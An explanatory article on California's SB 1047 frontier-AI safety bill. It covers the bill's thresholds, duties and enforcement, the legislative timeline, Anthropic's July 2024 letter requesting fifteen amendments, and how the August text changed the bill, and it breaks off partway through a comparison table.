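# Anthropic, OpenAI and California's SB 1047: the 2024 dispute over whether a safety-minded lab helped or weakened AI regulation

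## What SB 1047 would have required, and who argued over it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies training the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

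SB 1047 divided people who agreed that AI could be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had each signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for major changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the amended bill probably did more good than harm. People still disagree about whether Anthropic improved the bill or weakened it.

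The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times. The account below describes the version dated 3 July 2024, which Anthropic addressed in its letter of 23 July.

### Which models and companies it reached

The number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model is a rough proxy for how capable it will be. The July text of SB 1047, reproduced in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. In the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, legislative staff estimated that this was roughly ten times the computing power used to train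 any existing model, which means the bill would not have applied to any developer at the time.

A company also became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill set no separate minimum cost for fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the bill's defenders exaggerated slightly when they promised that it covered only models costing more than $100 million.

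Below that fine-tuning threshold, the original developer remained responsible and had to account for risks from copies and modified copies as well as from the model itself. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could do this. OpenAI had said that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, some 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour long before the law made them responsible for it. To address this, the staff proposed letting a state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, apart from inflation adjustments.

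All the precautions were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure for which the model gave precise instructions, or a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. Harm from information that people could get elsewhere did not count, nor did bias, fraud or lost jobs, which most other AI bills are about.

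### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity good enough to keep out sophisticated attackers, a way to shut the model down promptly, and a safety and security protocol (SSP). The developer would have written the SSP itself, choosing how to meet goals set by the state.

A company that kept to its SSP had to be able to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the July text, this did not mean full or practical certainty, but the text defined the phrase no further. Courts would have had to decide how much less than certainty was enough.

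Other requirements were more concrete. The SSP had to name specific tests and the results that would count as good enough, and describe the procedure in enough detail for a third party to replicate it. For example, a company worried that its next model might help an amateur make a pathogen might have planned a trial comparing amateurs with and without the model. Its SSP would have had to describe the trial and state how large a difference in performance would stop the company from calling the model safe, so that an outside laboratory could run the same trial and compare results. The SSP also had to cover what might happen when other people modified the model after training, and state its rules objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had obeyed them.

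Finally, the SSP had to spell out the conditions for a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training, the model, and every derivative that the developer controlled. Earlier drafts had alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The June rewrite limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, install reasonable safeguards, and make sure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it. An earlier draft had told developers to "refrain" from release. The committee's staff, citing a dictionary, worried that a company could satisfy that wording by trying its best, so they replaced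 it with a prohibition.

After release, the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model acting autonomously. From 2028 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill did not require the state's permission to train or release a model.

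The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second to run customer checks like those banks run. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer bought enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and means of payment, judge whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off.

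The other was a pricing rule. Developers selling access to covered models, and operators selling time on clusters, would have had to publish a uniform price schedule and could not have discriminated unlawfully between buyers, though cluster operators could have offered discounts to universities and public bodies. The rule fits a separate aim in the bill's preamble, that academics and startups should have access to computing power, and has little to do with catastrophes. CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would have built if a later budget funded it, fits the same aim.

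### Who would have enforced it

The July text created a Frontier Model Division (FMD) inside the state's Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. The FMD would have received the SSPs, reviewed the annual certifications, published summaries and anonymised incident reports, and updated the computing thresholds. It would also have issued guidance on preventing critical harm, which developers had only to "consider". But the FMD would also have drafted model jury instructions for cases under the bill, so a company that ignored its views might still have faced them in court. Those instructions would have covered how a company's SSP compared with those of similar companies and how to treat the FMD's own regulations.

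The bill would have let California's Attorney General sue developers. Breaking any of the duties would have been unlawful even if no one was harmed. For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages, and developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability onto customers.

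Injunctive relief, a court order to do or stop doing something, was harder to get. A judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The property damage did not have to reach $500 million, and any amount was enough. A poor SSP alone could not justify a shutdown, though it could lead to a fine. The July text therefore allowed pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action by the state before any catastrophe, but mainly through fines unless the model had already caused damage or posed an imminent danger. Anthropic's July letter proposed to give up most of this early enforcement and rely on liability after the fact.

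The bill also relied on employees as a check on developers. A developer could not stop its staff from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking the rules. The same protection applied to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover, and it extended to contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. The committee's staff plainly had a recent case in mind, since their June analysis opened with a long quotation from "A Right to Warn", an open letter that current and former employees of frontier companies had published that month.

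### From introduction to veto

A California bill starts in one house, which for SB 1047 was the Senate. Committees that cover its subject hear it first and may amend it. If it would cost the state money, it then goes to an appropriations committee, which puts expensive bills in a "suspense file" and decides on them all at one hearing. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024) for 15 August shows the possible outcomes: pass, pass as amended, or hold, which normally stops a bill for the year. The full house votes next, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto, according to ACLU California Action's *Glossary of Terms*.

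Except for the entry on Anthropic's letter, the dates and votes for SB 1047 come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the legislative record.

- 7 February: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 2 April: the Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0.
- 23 April: the Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it, 11–0.
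- 6 May: the Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file.
- 16 May: the same committee releases it with amendments, 5–0.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 18 June: the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves a rewritten version, 8–0.
- 2 July: the Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1.
- 3 July: the Assembly amends it into the July text.
- 23 July: Anthropic sends its letter asking for major amendments.
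- 7 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file.
- 15 August: the same committee releases it with amendments, 11–3.
- 19 August: the Assembly adopts those amendments, which produce the August text.
- 22 August: the Assembly makes its last changes.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 9 September: the legislature sends it to the governor.
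- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it.

Governor Gavin Newsom had one day left to act on the bill. The deadline was 30 September, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024).

Industry had already influenced the bill's text before Anthropic wrote its letter. Early drafts let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The June rewrite removed the exemption, which answered the complaint but made the bill stricter, because every covered model was now subject to all the duties. By July the legislature had softened two other provisions. It based fines on computing costs alone instead of all development costs except labour,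 and it required the yearly audit instead of an auditor's certificate before release.

### The people on each side

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that champion it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research and advocacy group led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks; Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. In an account of the supporters' side published on his blog Astral Codex Ten after the veto, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute and thinks someone struck a deal to merge the two wish lists.

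The bill's best-known scientific support came on 7 August, the day the bill went onto the suspense file. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. They stressed that the bill did not require licensing or prior approval, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not impose strict liability, which would make a company pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. They replied to investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Large developers had already promised many of the same measures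 voluntarily, but the four did not trust companies to keep such promises under commercial pressure.

They were right that the bill did not require licensing, as the July text shows. They claimed it was less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China but offered no comparison to support this. They also gave a fuller answer to the worry that startups would leave California than to the harder one about open-source models.

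Other academics opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) reported that same week that researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had written against it, as had the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that its "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. The July text does not support her claim about the switch, because the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. But a company that released its model openly would still have had to judge beforehand what others might turn it into, which was a real burden.

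Much of the push for the bill came from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community is a network centered on the online forum LessWrong, and many of its members fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and it funds and staffs much of the work on AI safety. Alexander, a prominent rationalist, recounts that someone he knew explained the risk from AI to Wiener in person some months before the senator took up the subject. To these communities, SB 1047 was a rare serious bill addressing a danger they had worried about for years, and it had a real chance of becoming law.

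They watched Anthropic more closely than any other company. Its founders had left OpenAI and started a rival in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose, and many people in both communities worked there or had friends who did. The main objection was that another frontier lab would speed up the race that everyone involved claimed to fear. The founders answered, in part, that a careful company at the frontier could shape the industry's norms, and that governments would listen to it when they wrote laws. Anyone who accepted this argument was accepting faster progress towards dangerous systems in exchange for this kind of help later. In July 2024 California's legislature was writing such a law, and Anthropic had sent it a letter about the bill.

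## Anthropic's July 2024 proposal to replace early enforcement with liability

Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's work on state and local policy, addressed the company's seven-page letter (Anthropic, 2024) to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and copied in Wiener. Wicks chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee that could rewrite the bill before the full Assembly voted on it. Dempsey headed the letter "Support if Amended", a formal position in California lobbying that promises support only if the legislature makes stated changes. Axios broke the news two days later in *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024).

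### Why Anthropic wanted a different law

Anthropic agreed with the bill's sponsors about the danger. Dempsey wrote that most current models could not cause a catastrophe, but that models probably could in the near future, either through misuse for cyberattacks or bioweapons or by acting destructively on their own. He also accepted that companies lacked strong enough reasons to manage these risks without regulation. Amodei was blunter in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He did not think anyone could trust AI companies to keep their voluntary safety plans unless somebody was watching, or that three careful companies out of five would be enough if the other two were careless.

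Anthropic already had a policy similar to the SSP, the bill's central requirement. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, commits the company to test each generation of models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer, had similar policies, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs. Anthropic had applied its RSP to two major product launches and considered the work a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million training a model. Dempsey wanted the law to keep what he called its "safety core": large developers should have a plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have some incentive to make it effective.

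In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also noted that developers already claimed to carry out risk assessments much like those in the bill, so they concluded that its requirements were "not onerous". Anthropic objected to the state judging whether a developer's plan was good enough, not to writing one.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Dempsey allowed that enforcement before any harm might make sense in a mature industry with known best practices. But he argued that best practices in AI safety still required original research, so a legislature or agency might require the wrong ones, and companies would then spend their time on tests that prevented no harm.

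Amodei also gave a political reason in the interview. If a law made companies hire lawyers and run tests on obviously harmless models, he expected people to decide within months that the safety risks were nonsense and to turn against regulation for good. He offered this as advice to the bill's supporters, but he had little evidence for it. The only law he mentioned was GDPR, Europe's privacy law, which he thought had slowed innovation, but Europe has kept it.

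Dempsey also worried that the Frontier Model Division would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience building frontier models. He wrote that, depending on its officials' opinions or politics, it might harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies.

The July text gave Anthropic some grounds for these objections. Companies would have chosen their own tests and only had to "consider" the FMD's guidance. But the text on LegiScan shows that this guidance could have included more specific requirements under the developers' duties, and the FMD's jury instructions might have carried its views into court. Dempsey did not mention that companies could revise their SSPs, provided they sent the FMD the new version within ten business days. The law would not have frozen any company's plan, but the official guidance and the courts' idea of "reasonable assurance" might have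 become fixed too early.

Anthropic's account of the timing is harder to accept. Dempsey described catastrophes as "still hypothetical", which supported giving companies time to experiment, but he also thought models would probably be able to cause one soon. He did not estimate how long the industry would need to settle on best practices, or propose a date for the state to start enforcing them.

### Liability for a poor plan

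Dempsey called his alternative a "deterrence model". Companies would choose their own precautions and face liability if a catastrophe followed from poor ones. He summarised it in three rules:

1. Any company developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish an SSP, but the state does not decide what goes in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state makes sure only that companies publish their SSPs and tell the truth about following them.
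3. If a catastrophe occurs, and a company's SSP fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to it, the company shares the liability, even if somebody else helped to cause the catastrophe.

The detailed amendments that follow Rule 2 in Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act before any harm if a company failed to develop, publish or implement an SSP, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Later summaries often say that Anthropic wanted to remove early enforcement altogether or keep it only for lying, and Rule 2 read alone does give that impression. Because the amendments covered failure to implement an SSP, the state could have held companies to their own promises, which Amodei said they could not be trusted to keep. Otherwise, a company could have published a demanding plan and then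 ignored it, as long as it admitted doing so.

The part about sharing liability was the most unusual. Ordinary negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but it is often difficult to win such a case against a manufacturer when a criminal deliberately misused its product. Dempsey wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, because it has no realistic way to prevent the attack. AI systems are different because they are intelligent, and developers can in principle train them not to take part in destructive acts. Developers therefore have a duty to investigate how people might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

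This is a good argument for holding AI developers to a higher standard than laptop manufacturers. It is most convincing when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests, and less so when the developer has published the model's weights, because other people can train the refusals away. But it does not establish when the state should enforce the duty. If developers can prevent misuse, a regulator could check beforehand whether they are trying to, and the July text would have allowed that. To oppose early enforcement, Dempsey needed the separate claim that regulators would not know what to check.

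In a lawsuit after a catastrophe, the published SSP would have been evidence of what the company had considered reasonable care, and lawyers could have compared it with other companies' plans. The FMD's jury instructions would already have prompted this comparison. Anthropic's proposal would have kept the comparison but limited it to the aftermath of a catastrophe. It would also have abolished the FMD, leaving judges and juries to decide what counted as best practice without its guidance.

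Dempsey thought the deterrence model would also appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. They could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This might not have reassured supporters of the bill, since they most wanted to regulate the companies that doubted the risks.

### The fifteen changes

The table lists every amendment that Anthropic asked for. Dempsey described the last nine as minor.

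| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | The Attorney General can sue over any breach of the duties | Allow suits only for failing to develop, publish or implement an SSP, for materially false statements about one, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Best practices are unsettled, and the state may enforce the wrong ones |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Proposed jury instructions compare companies' SSPs | Make the quality of the SSP a factor in whether the developer took reasonable care | Companies get freedom beforehand and an incentive to use it well |
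| FMD | A new agency issues guidance and updates the computing thresholds | Abolish it, and let the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) raise the thresholds after public comment | With less to enforce, the state does not need it, and the law becomes more predictable |
| Pricing | Sellers of models and computing time publish uniform prices | Delete | It has nothing to do with catastrophes and may affect markets in unintended ways |
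| Cloud customer checks | Cluster operators verify customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model | Delete | It duplicates federal requirements and falls outside developer safety |
| Subject of whistleblowing | Protects warnings about breaches of the duties, or about any model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Protect only employees' reports of false statements or failure to follow the SSP | Broad wording could encourage spurious reports that leak intellectual property or disrupt companies |
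| Contractors | Whistleblower rules bind contractors and subcontractors | Remove these requirements | They could reach thousands of businesses, from data labellers to food vendors |
| Detail of tests | Third parties must be able to replicate the tests | Lower the expectation | Companies are still learning, and cannot specify every test before a training run that lasts months |
| External testing | The wording might forbid outside testing of a model that the company has not yet tested | Remove the problem | It is a possible catch-22 |
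| Criminal penalties | Officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | The bill does not need them to achieve its main aims |
| Critical harm | Includes other harms of comparable severity, with no military exception | Remove this catch-all, and exclude military and intelligence operations that serve US national security objectives | The catch-all is vague, companies should not be liable for authorised use of force, and defence is a federal matter |
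| Access to SSPs | Developers file them with the FMD | Publish a redacted version and keep a copy for five years | Without the FMD, there is nowhere to file them |
| Fine-tuning | A company becomes the developer of a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | Use $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | It is more objective and predictable, and limits the duties to larger companies |
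| Deletion of weights | A court can order it after harm or on imminent risk | Replace it with "full securing", which deletes all but a few highly secured copies | Deletion irreversibly destroys an expensive asset |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | A short deadline distracts the people who are responding |

Publishing the SSPs, as Anthropic proposed, would have strengthened the bill in one respect, by letting journalists, researchers and competitors read them, apart from the redactions. Under the July text, companies would have sent the SSPs to the FMD, and the public would have seen only the agency's summaries of companies' annual certifications. The legislature adopted a modified version of Anthropic's request. According to CalMatters, the final bill required companies to keep an unredacted SSP for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to let the Attorney General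 see it.

Some of the other requests would have reduced safety only slightly. The pricing rule had no obvious connection to catastrophes. It is also hard to see how "full securing" would have harmed the public, as long as the remaining copies were secure. Investigators might even have wanted a copy of a model that had just caused a disaster.

The cloud customer checks had a clearer use. Someone who secretly trained a covered model would not publish an SSP, so the cloud provider's records might be the only way to find out about the model. Dempsey did not name the federal requirements that he thought already covered these checks.

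Dempsey also did not explain who would receive incident reports, such as a report of stolen weights, once the FMD was gone. A thief can copy weights in far less time than either deadline allows, but under Anthropic's version the state might not have heard about the theft for two weeks. Dempsey based his objection on Anthropic's experience of deploying models, and staff handling an incident do have more urgent work than writing to an agency. A brief first notice followed by a full report would have addressed this problem, but he did not propose one.

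Anthropic's proposed fine-tuning threshold would not always have had the effect that Anthropic described. The July text's threshold came to roughly $30 million of computing. For a model that cost $100 million, Anthropic's threshold was $10 million, so it would have covered more fine-tuners than the July text did. The two thresholds are about equal for a $300 million model, and Anthropic's is higher for more expensive models, reaching $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. One advantage of a threshold in dollars is that it does not become easier to reach as computing gets cheaper.

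Anthropic's fear about contractors had some basis in the text. The duty to tell staff about their rights applied only to people working on covered models, but the duty to provide an anonymous reporting channel applied to "any contractor or subcontractor". An amendment could have fixed this without dropping contractors altogether, and outside testers are among the people most likely to notice a dangerous capability. Narrowing the subject of protected reports was a larger change. The July text protected an employee who warned the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic's version would have protected the employee only if the company had lied or failed to follow its SSP. Dempsey said that existing whistleblower protections in California's Labor Code would remain.

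Read literally, Dempsey's three grounds for early enforcement would have made it hard to enforce the yearly independent audit and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He did not ask Wicks to remove either requirement. But the Attorney General could not have sued a company just for skipping the audit, and the state could not have acted on an unreasonable risk until it was both imminent and catastrophic, unless the company had also lied or broken its own plan.

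### A company with an inadequate plan

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model in 2026. Under its two-page SSP, a few engineers will talk to the model for a week, and the company will release it unless one of them is alarmed. The SSP does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, define an alarming result, consider what might happen if someone fine-tuned the model, or explain when the company would shut it down. The company publishes the plan, follows it exactly and releases the model, which has not harmed anyone.

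Under the July text, the company would have broken the law. Its SSP has none of the specific tests, replicable procedures or shutdown conditions that the text required, and it doesn't cover later modifications. The FMD would have had a copy and could have advised the Attorney General of a possible violation. The officer who signed the yearly certification would also have had to assess the risk that the SSP was insufficient, and many officers would probably have asked for a better plan before signing.

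If the Attorney General sued and won, a court could have fined the company up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation, and the state could have recovered its legal fees. But with no harm done and no imminent danger, the limit on injunctive relief would have stopped the court from ordering the company to withdraw the model, so even under the stricter bill the company could have paid the fine and kept selling it. The limit would probably also have stopped the court from ordering the company to rewrite its SSP. The Attorney General might have tried to use a clause that let courts grant "any other relief" they thought appropriate, but judges usually let a specific limit override a general power.

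Under Anthropic's version, the state could not have acted against a company that had developed, published and implemented a safety and security protocol (SSP) and told the truth about it, if there was no sign of an imminent catastrophe. The bill would not have protected an employee who thought the protocol was dangerously thin and told the Attorney General. The public could have read the protocol and complained, and customers might have gone elsewhere.

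The state could have acted if the engineers had stopped after two days, because the company would then have failed to implement its SSP. If the company had also claimed that they finished the week, it would have made a false statement. The penalties would presumably have been the same as in the July text, since Dempsey asked for fewer grounds for suing, not lower fines. Under the proposal, a company that promised rigorous tests could have been fined for missing one, while a company that promised very little could have avoided a fine by doing only what it promised.

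Anthropic's answer was that the second company would be held liable later. If terrorists had used its model to make a pathogen and caused mass casualties, a court would have considered the quality of the SSP when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A plan that never mentioned biological weapons would have weighed heavily against it, and the company could have shared the liability even though the terrorists carried out the attack. The two versions differ mainly on whether that prospect would make the company write a better plan in the first place. The new clause would also have applied only to catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If the model had caused $50 million in damage, victims would have had to rely on existing law, whereas under the July text a judge could have considered a shutdown.

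The example is unfair to Anthropic in one way. Even with the science unsettled, the plan clearly contains no real tests, so the argument that the state might enforce the wrong standards is weak. That argument is much stronger if two competent companies disagree about how much help a model can give an amateur biologist before it becomes too dangerous to release. A judge would then have had little basis for deciding which plan offered "reasonable assurance". The legislature could have treated the two cases differently by enforcing the requirement to name tests and thresholds while leaving their adequacy to liability. Anthropic did not suggest this compromise, and its request to relax the rules on replicable tests would have made the compromise harder to enforce.

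### What Anthropic promised in return

Dempsey argued that provisions outside SB 1047's core safety measures caused much of the opposition to the bill, and that a narrower bill could win wider support. He did not name any opponent who would change sides.

Anthropic promised to support the bill only "if all of our proposed amendments are made". If the committee accepted some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result. Even if legislators had agreed to fourteen of the fifteen changes and refused only to extend the reporting deadline, the company would not have been committed to supporting the bill. The full list was itself slightly uncertain, because Dempsey introduced the minor changes with "such as". People were right to describe the letter as conditional support, but the condition was much stricter than the heading suggests.

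This let Anthropic decide later whether to support the bill. It also gave Wicks's committee little reason to accept the requests it liked least, because accepting most of Anthropic's requests would not guarantee the company's support. The committee released the bill on 15 August, 23 days after the date on the letter. It had adopted some of Anthropic's amendments, changed others and refused the rest.

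## The August 2024 amendments and Anthropic's qualified final letter

When the Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 1047 on 15 August, Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Anthropic said only that it would review the new wording when it became available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Six days later, Amodei told Newsom the bill now looked "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

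Readers can check that claim against the text the legislature passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), although it includes some changes from 22 August, the day after Amodei wrote. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* had already listed most of the amendments by then. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present them favourably.

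### Fines, court orders and perjury

The August amendments narrowed the bill's fines for developers from any breach to those that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fines stayed the same.

The legislature went further here than Anthropic had asked. A developer that published no SSP, ignored its SSP or lied about it would not have been fined unless it also caused harm or an imminent risk. A false statement to the Attorney General might still have broken other laws.

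The rules on injunctive relief changed in the opposite direction. The August text dropped the condition that a model must already have caused some damage or posed an imminent risk. It also stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies but still allowed "any other relief" a court thought appropriate. Calvin called this a simplification, because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He considered that standard high but reachable. Since the bill no longer set its own standard, judges would have decided how strict the test would be.

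In the earlier example, a company spent $200 million on computing power and wrote a two-page SSP with no real tests in it. Under the July text, the state could have fined the company up to $20 million but probably could not have made it write a better plan. Under the August text, the state could not have fined it but could have asked a judge to order a proper testing procedure. The state would have had to show that the poor plan threatened irreparable injury, which would have been difficult if the model seemed harmless and easier if experts had testified that it could help someone make a pathogen.

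A company that can spend $200 million on training might fear a court order to change its plans more than a $20 million fine. Removing the fines therefore weakened the bill less than it first appears, if courts were willing to grant injunctions. Otherwise, the state would have had very little power over a careless company before its model did damage.

The August text also removed the bill's new perjury liability for false statements of compliance, though a senior officer still had to sign the statement each year. Calvin pointed out that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would have applied, so lying would still have carried legal risk.

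### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The July text required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August text instead required "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law and means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

Reasonable assurance is about how confident a company can be in the result, while reasonable care is about what the company did. If nobody has a good test for whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, a company that runs the best available tests and adds sensible safeguards has probably taken reasonable care. It is much less clear that the company can give reasonable assurance, and under the July text it might have had to wait until better tests existed.

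Anthropic had not requested this change. Dempsey had cited "reasonable assurance" as an example of a standard the state should not enforce before any harm occurred, and had used "reasonable care" only when discussing liability after a catastrophe. The legislature applied reasonable care in both cases.

The August text also told courts what to consider when deciding whether a company had met the standard:

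- the quality of its SSP
- how faithfully it had followed the SSP
- how the SSP compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive. Under the July text, the comparison between companies would have appeared only in the FMD's proposed jury instructions, which the state's courts could have rejected. The August text put it in the bill itself.

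The August amendments kept the ban on releasing a dangerous model but narrowed it in one way and broadened it in another. In July, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The amendments changed this to "will cause or materially enable", which is harder to prove. They also extended the ban from commercial or public use to any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law, so it would have applied to a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research.

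The legislature also tightened the exception for harm from information available elsewhere. The August text excused a developer only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers well enough for someone to release a bioweapon. An expert might have done this without the model, but an ordinary person could not have, so the exception would not have applied.

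### What replaced the Frontier Model Division

The amendments cut the FMD from the bill, along with its power to charge fees, its work on jury instructions, its public summaries of companies' certifications and its role in advising on AI emergencies. Calvin wrote that the FMD's three most important jobs went to GovOps, which would have updated the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and written rules for auditors.

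The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the FMD, and expanded it from five members to nine. They added seats for experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GovOps's regulations and guidance would have needed the Board's approval to take effect. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have had a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, which in practice would have excluded anyone who held shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.

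Anthropic had wanted GovOps to be able only to raise the thresholds, but the August text would also have let it lower the computing thresholds. From 2027, GovOps would have issued guidance every year. As with the FMD's guidance, companies would have had to consider it but not to follow it.

The final text made audits stricter and moved the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026. Companies would have had to publish a redacted copy of each audit report and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important could have been fined. GovOps's rules for auditors would have been binding, unlike the FMD's, but they were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first audits might have taken place without them.

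These audits would have partly made up for the lost fines. An auditor reviewing the two-page SSP would have had to list the company's breaches, and the public could have read about them. Under the July text, the FMD would have received the audit reports and the public would have seen only summaries.

### Anthropic's fifteen requests

By a provision-by-provision count, the legislature adopted five of the requests in Anthropic's July letter, adopted six in part and refused four.

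| Anthropic's request | August text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit early suits to a missing, unpublished or ignored SSP, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Allows no fines on developers without harm or imminent risk, but allows injunctions against any breach | Partly adopted |
| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in reasonable care | Lists it as one of four factors | Adopted |
| Abolish the FMD and let GovOps raise the thresholds | Abolishes the FMD, but GovOps also issues guidance and binding audit rules | Partly adopted |
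| Delete the pricing rule | Deletes it | Adopted |
| Delete the cloud customer checks | Keeps them, with fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones | Refused |
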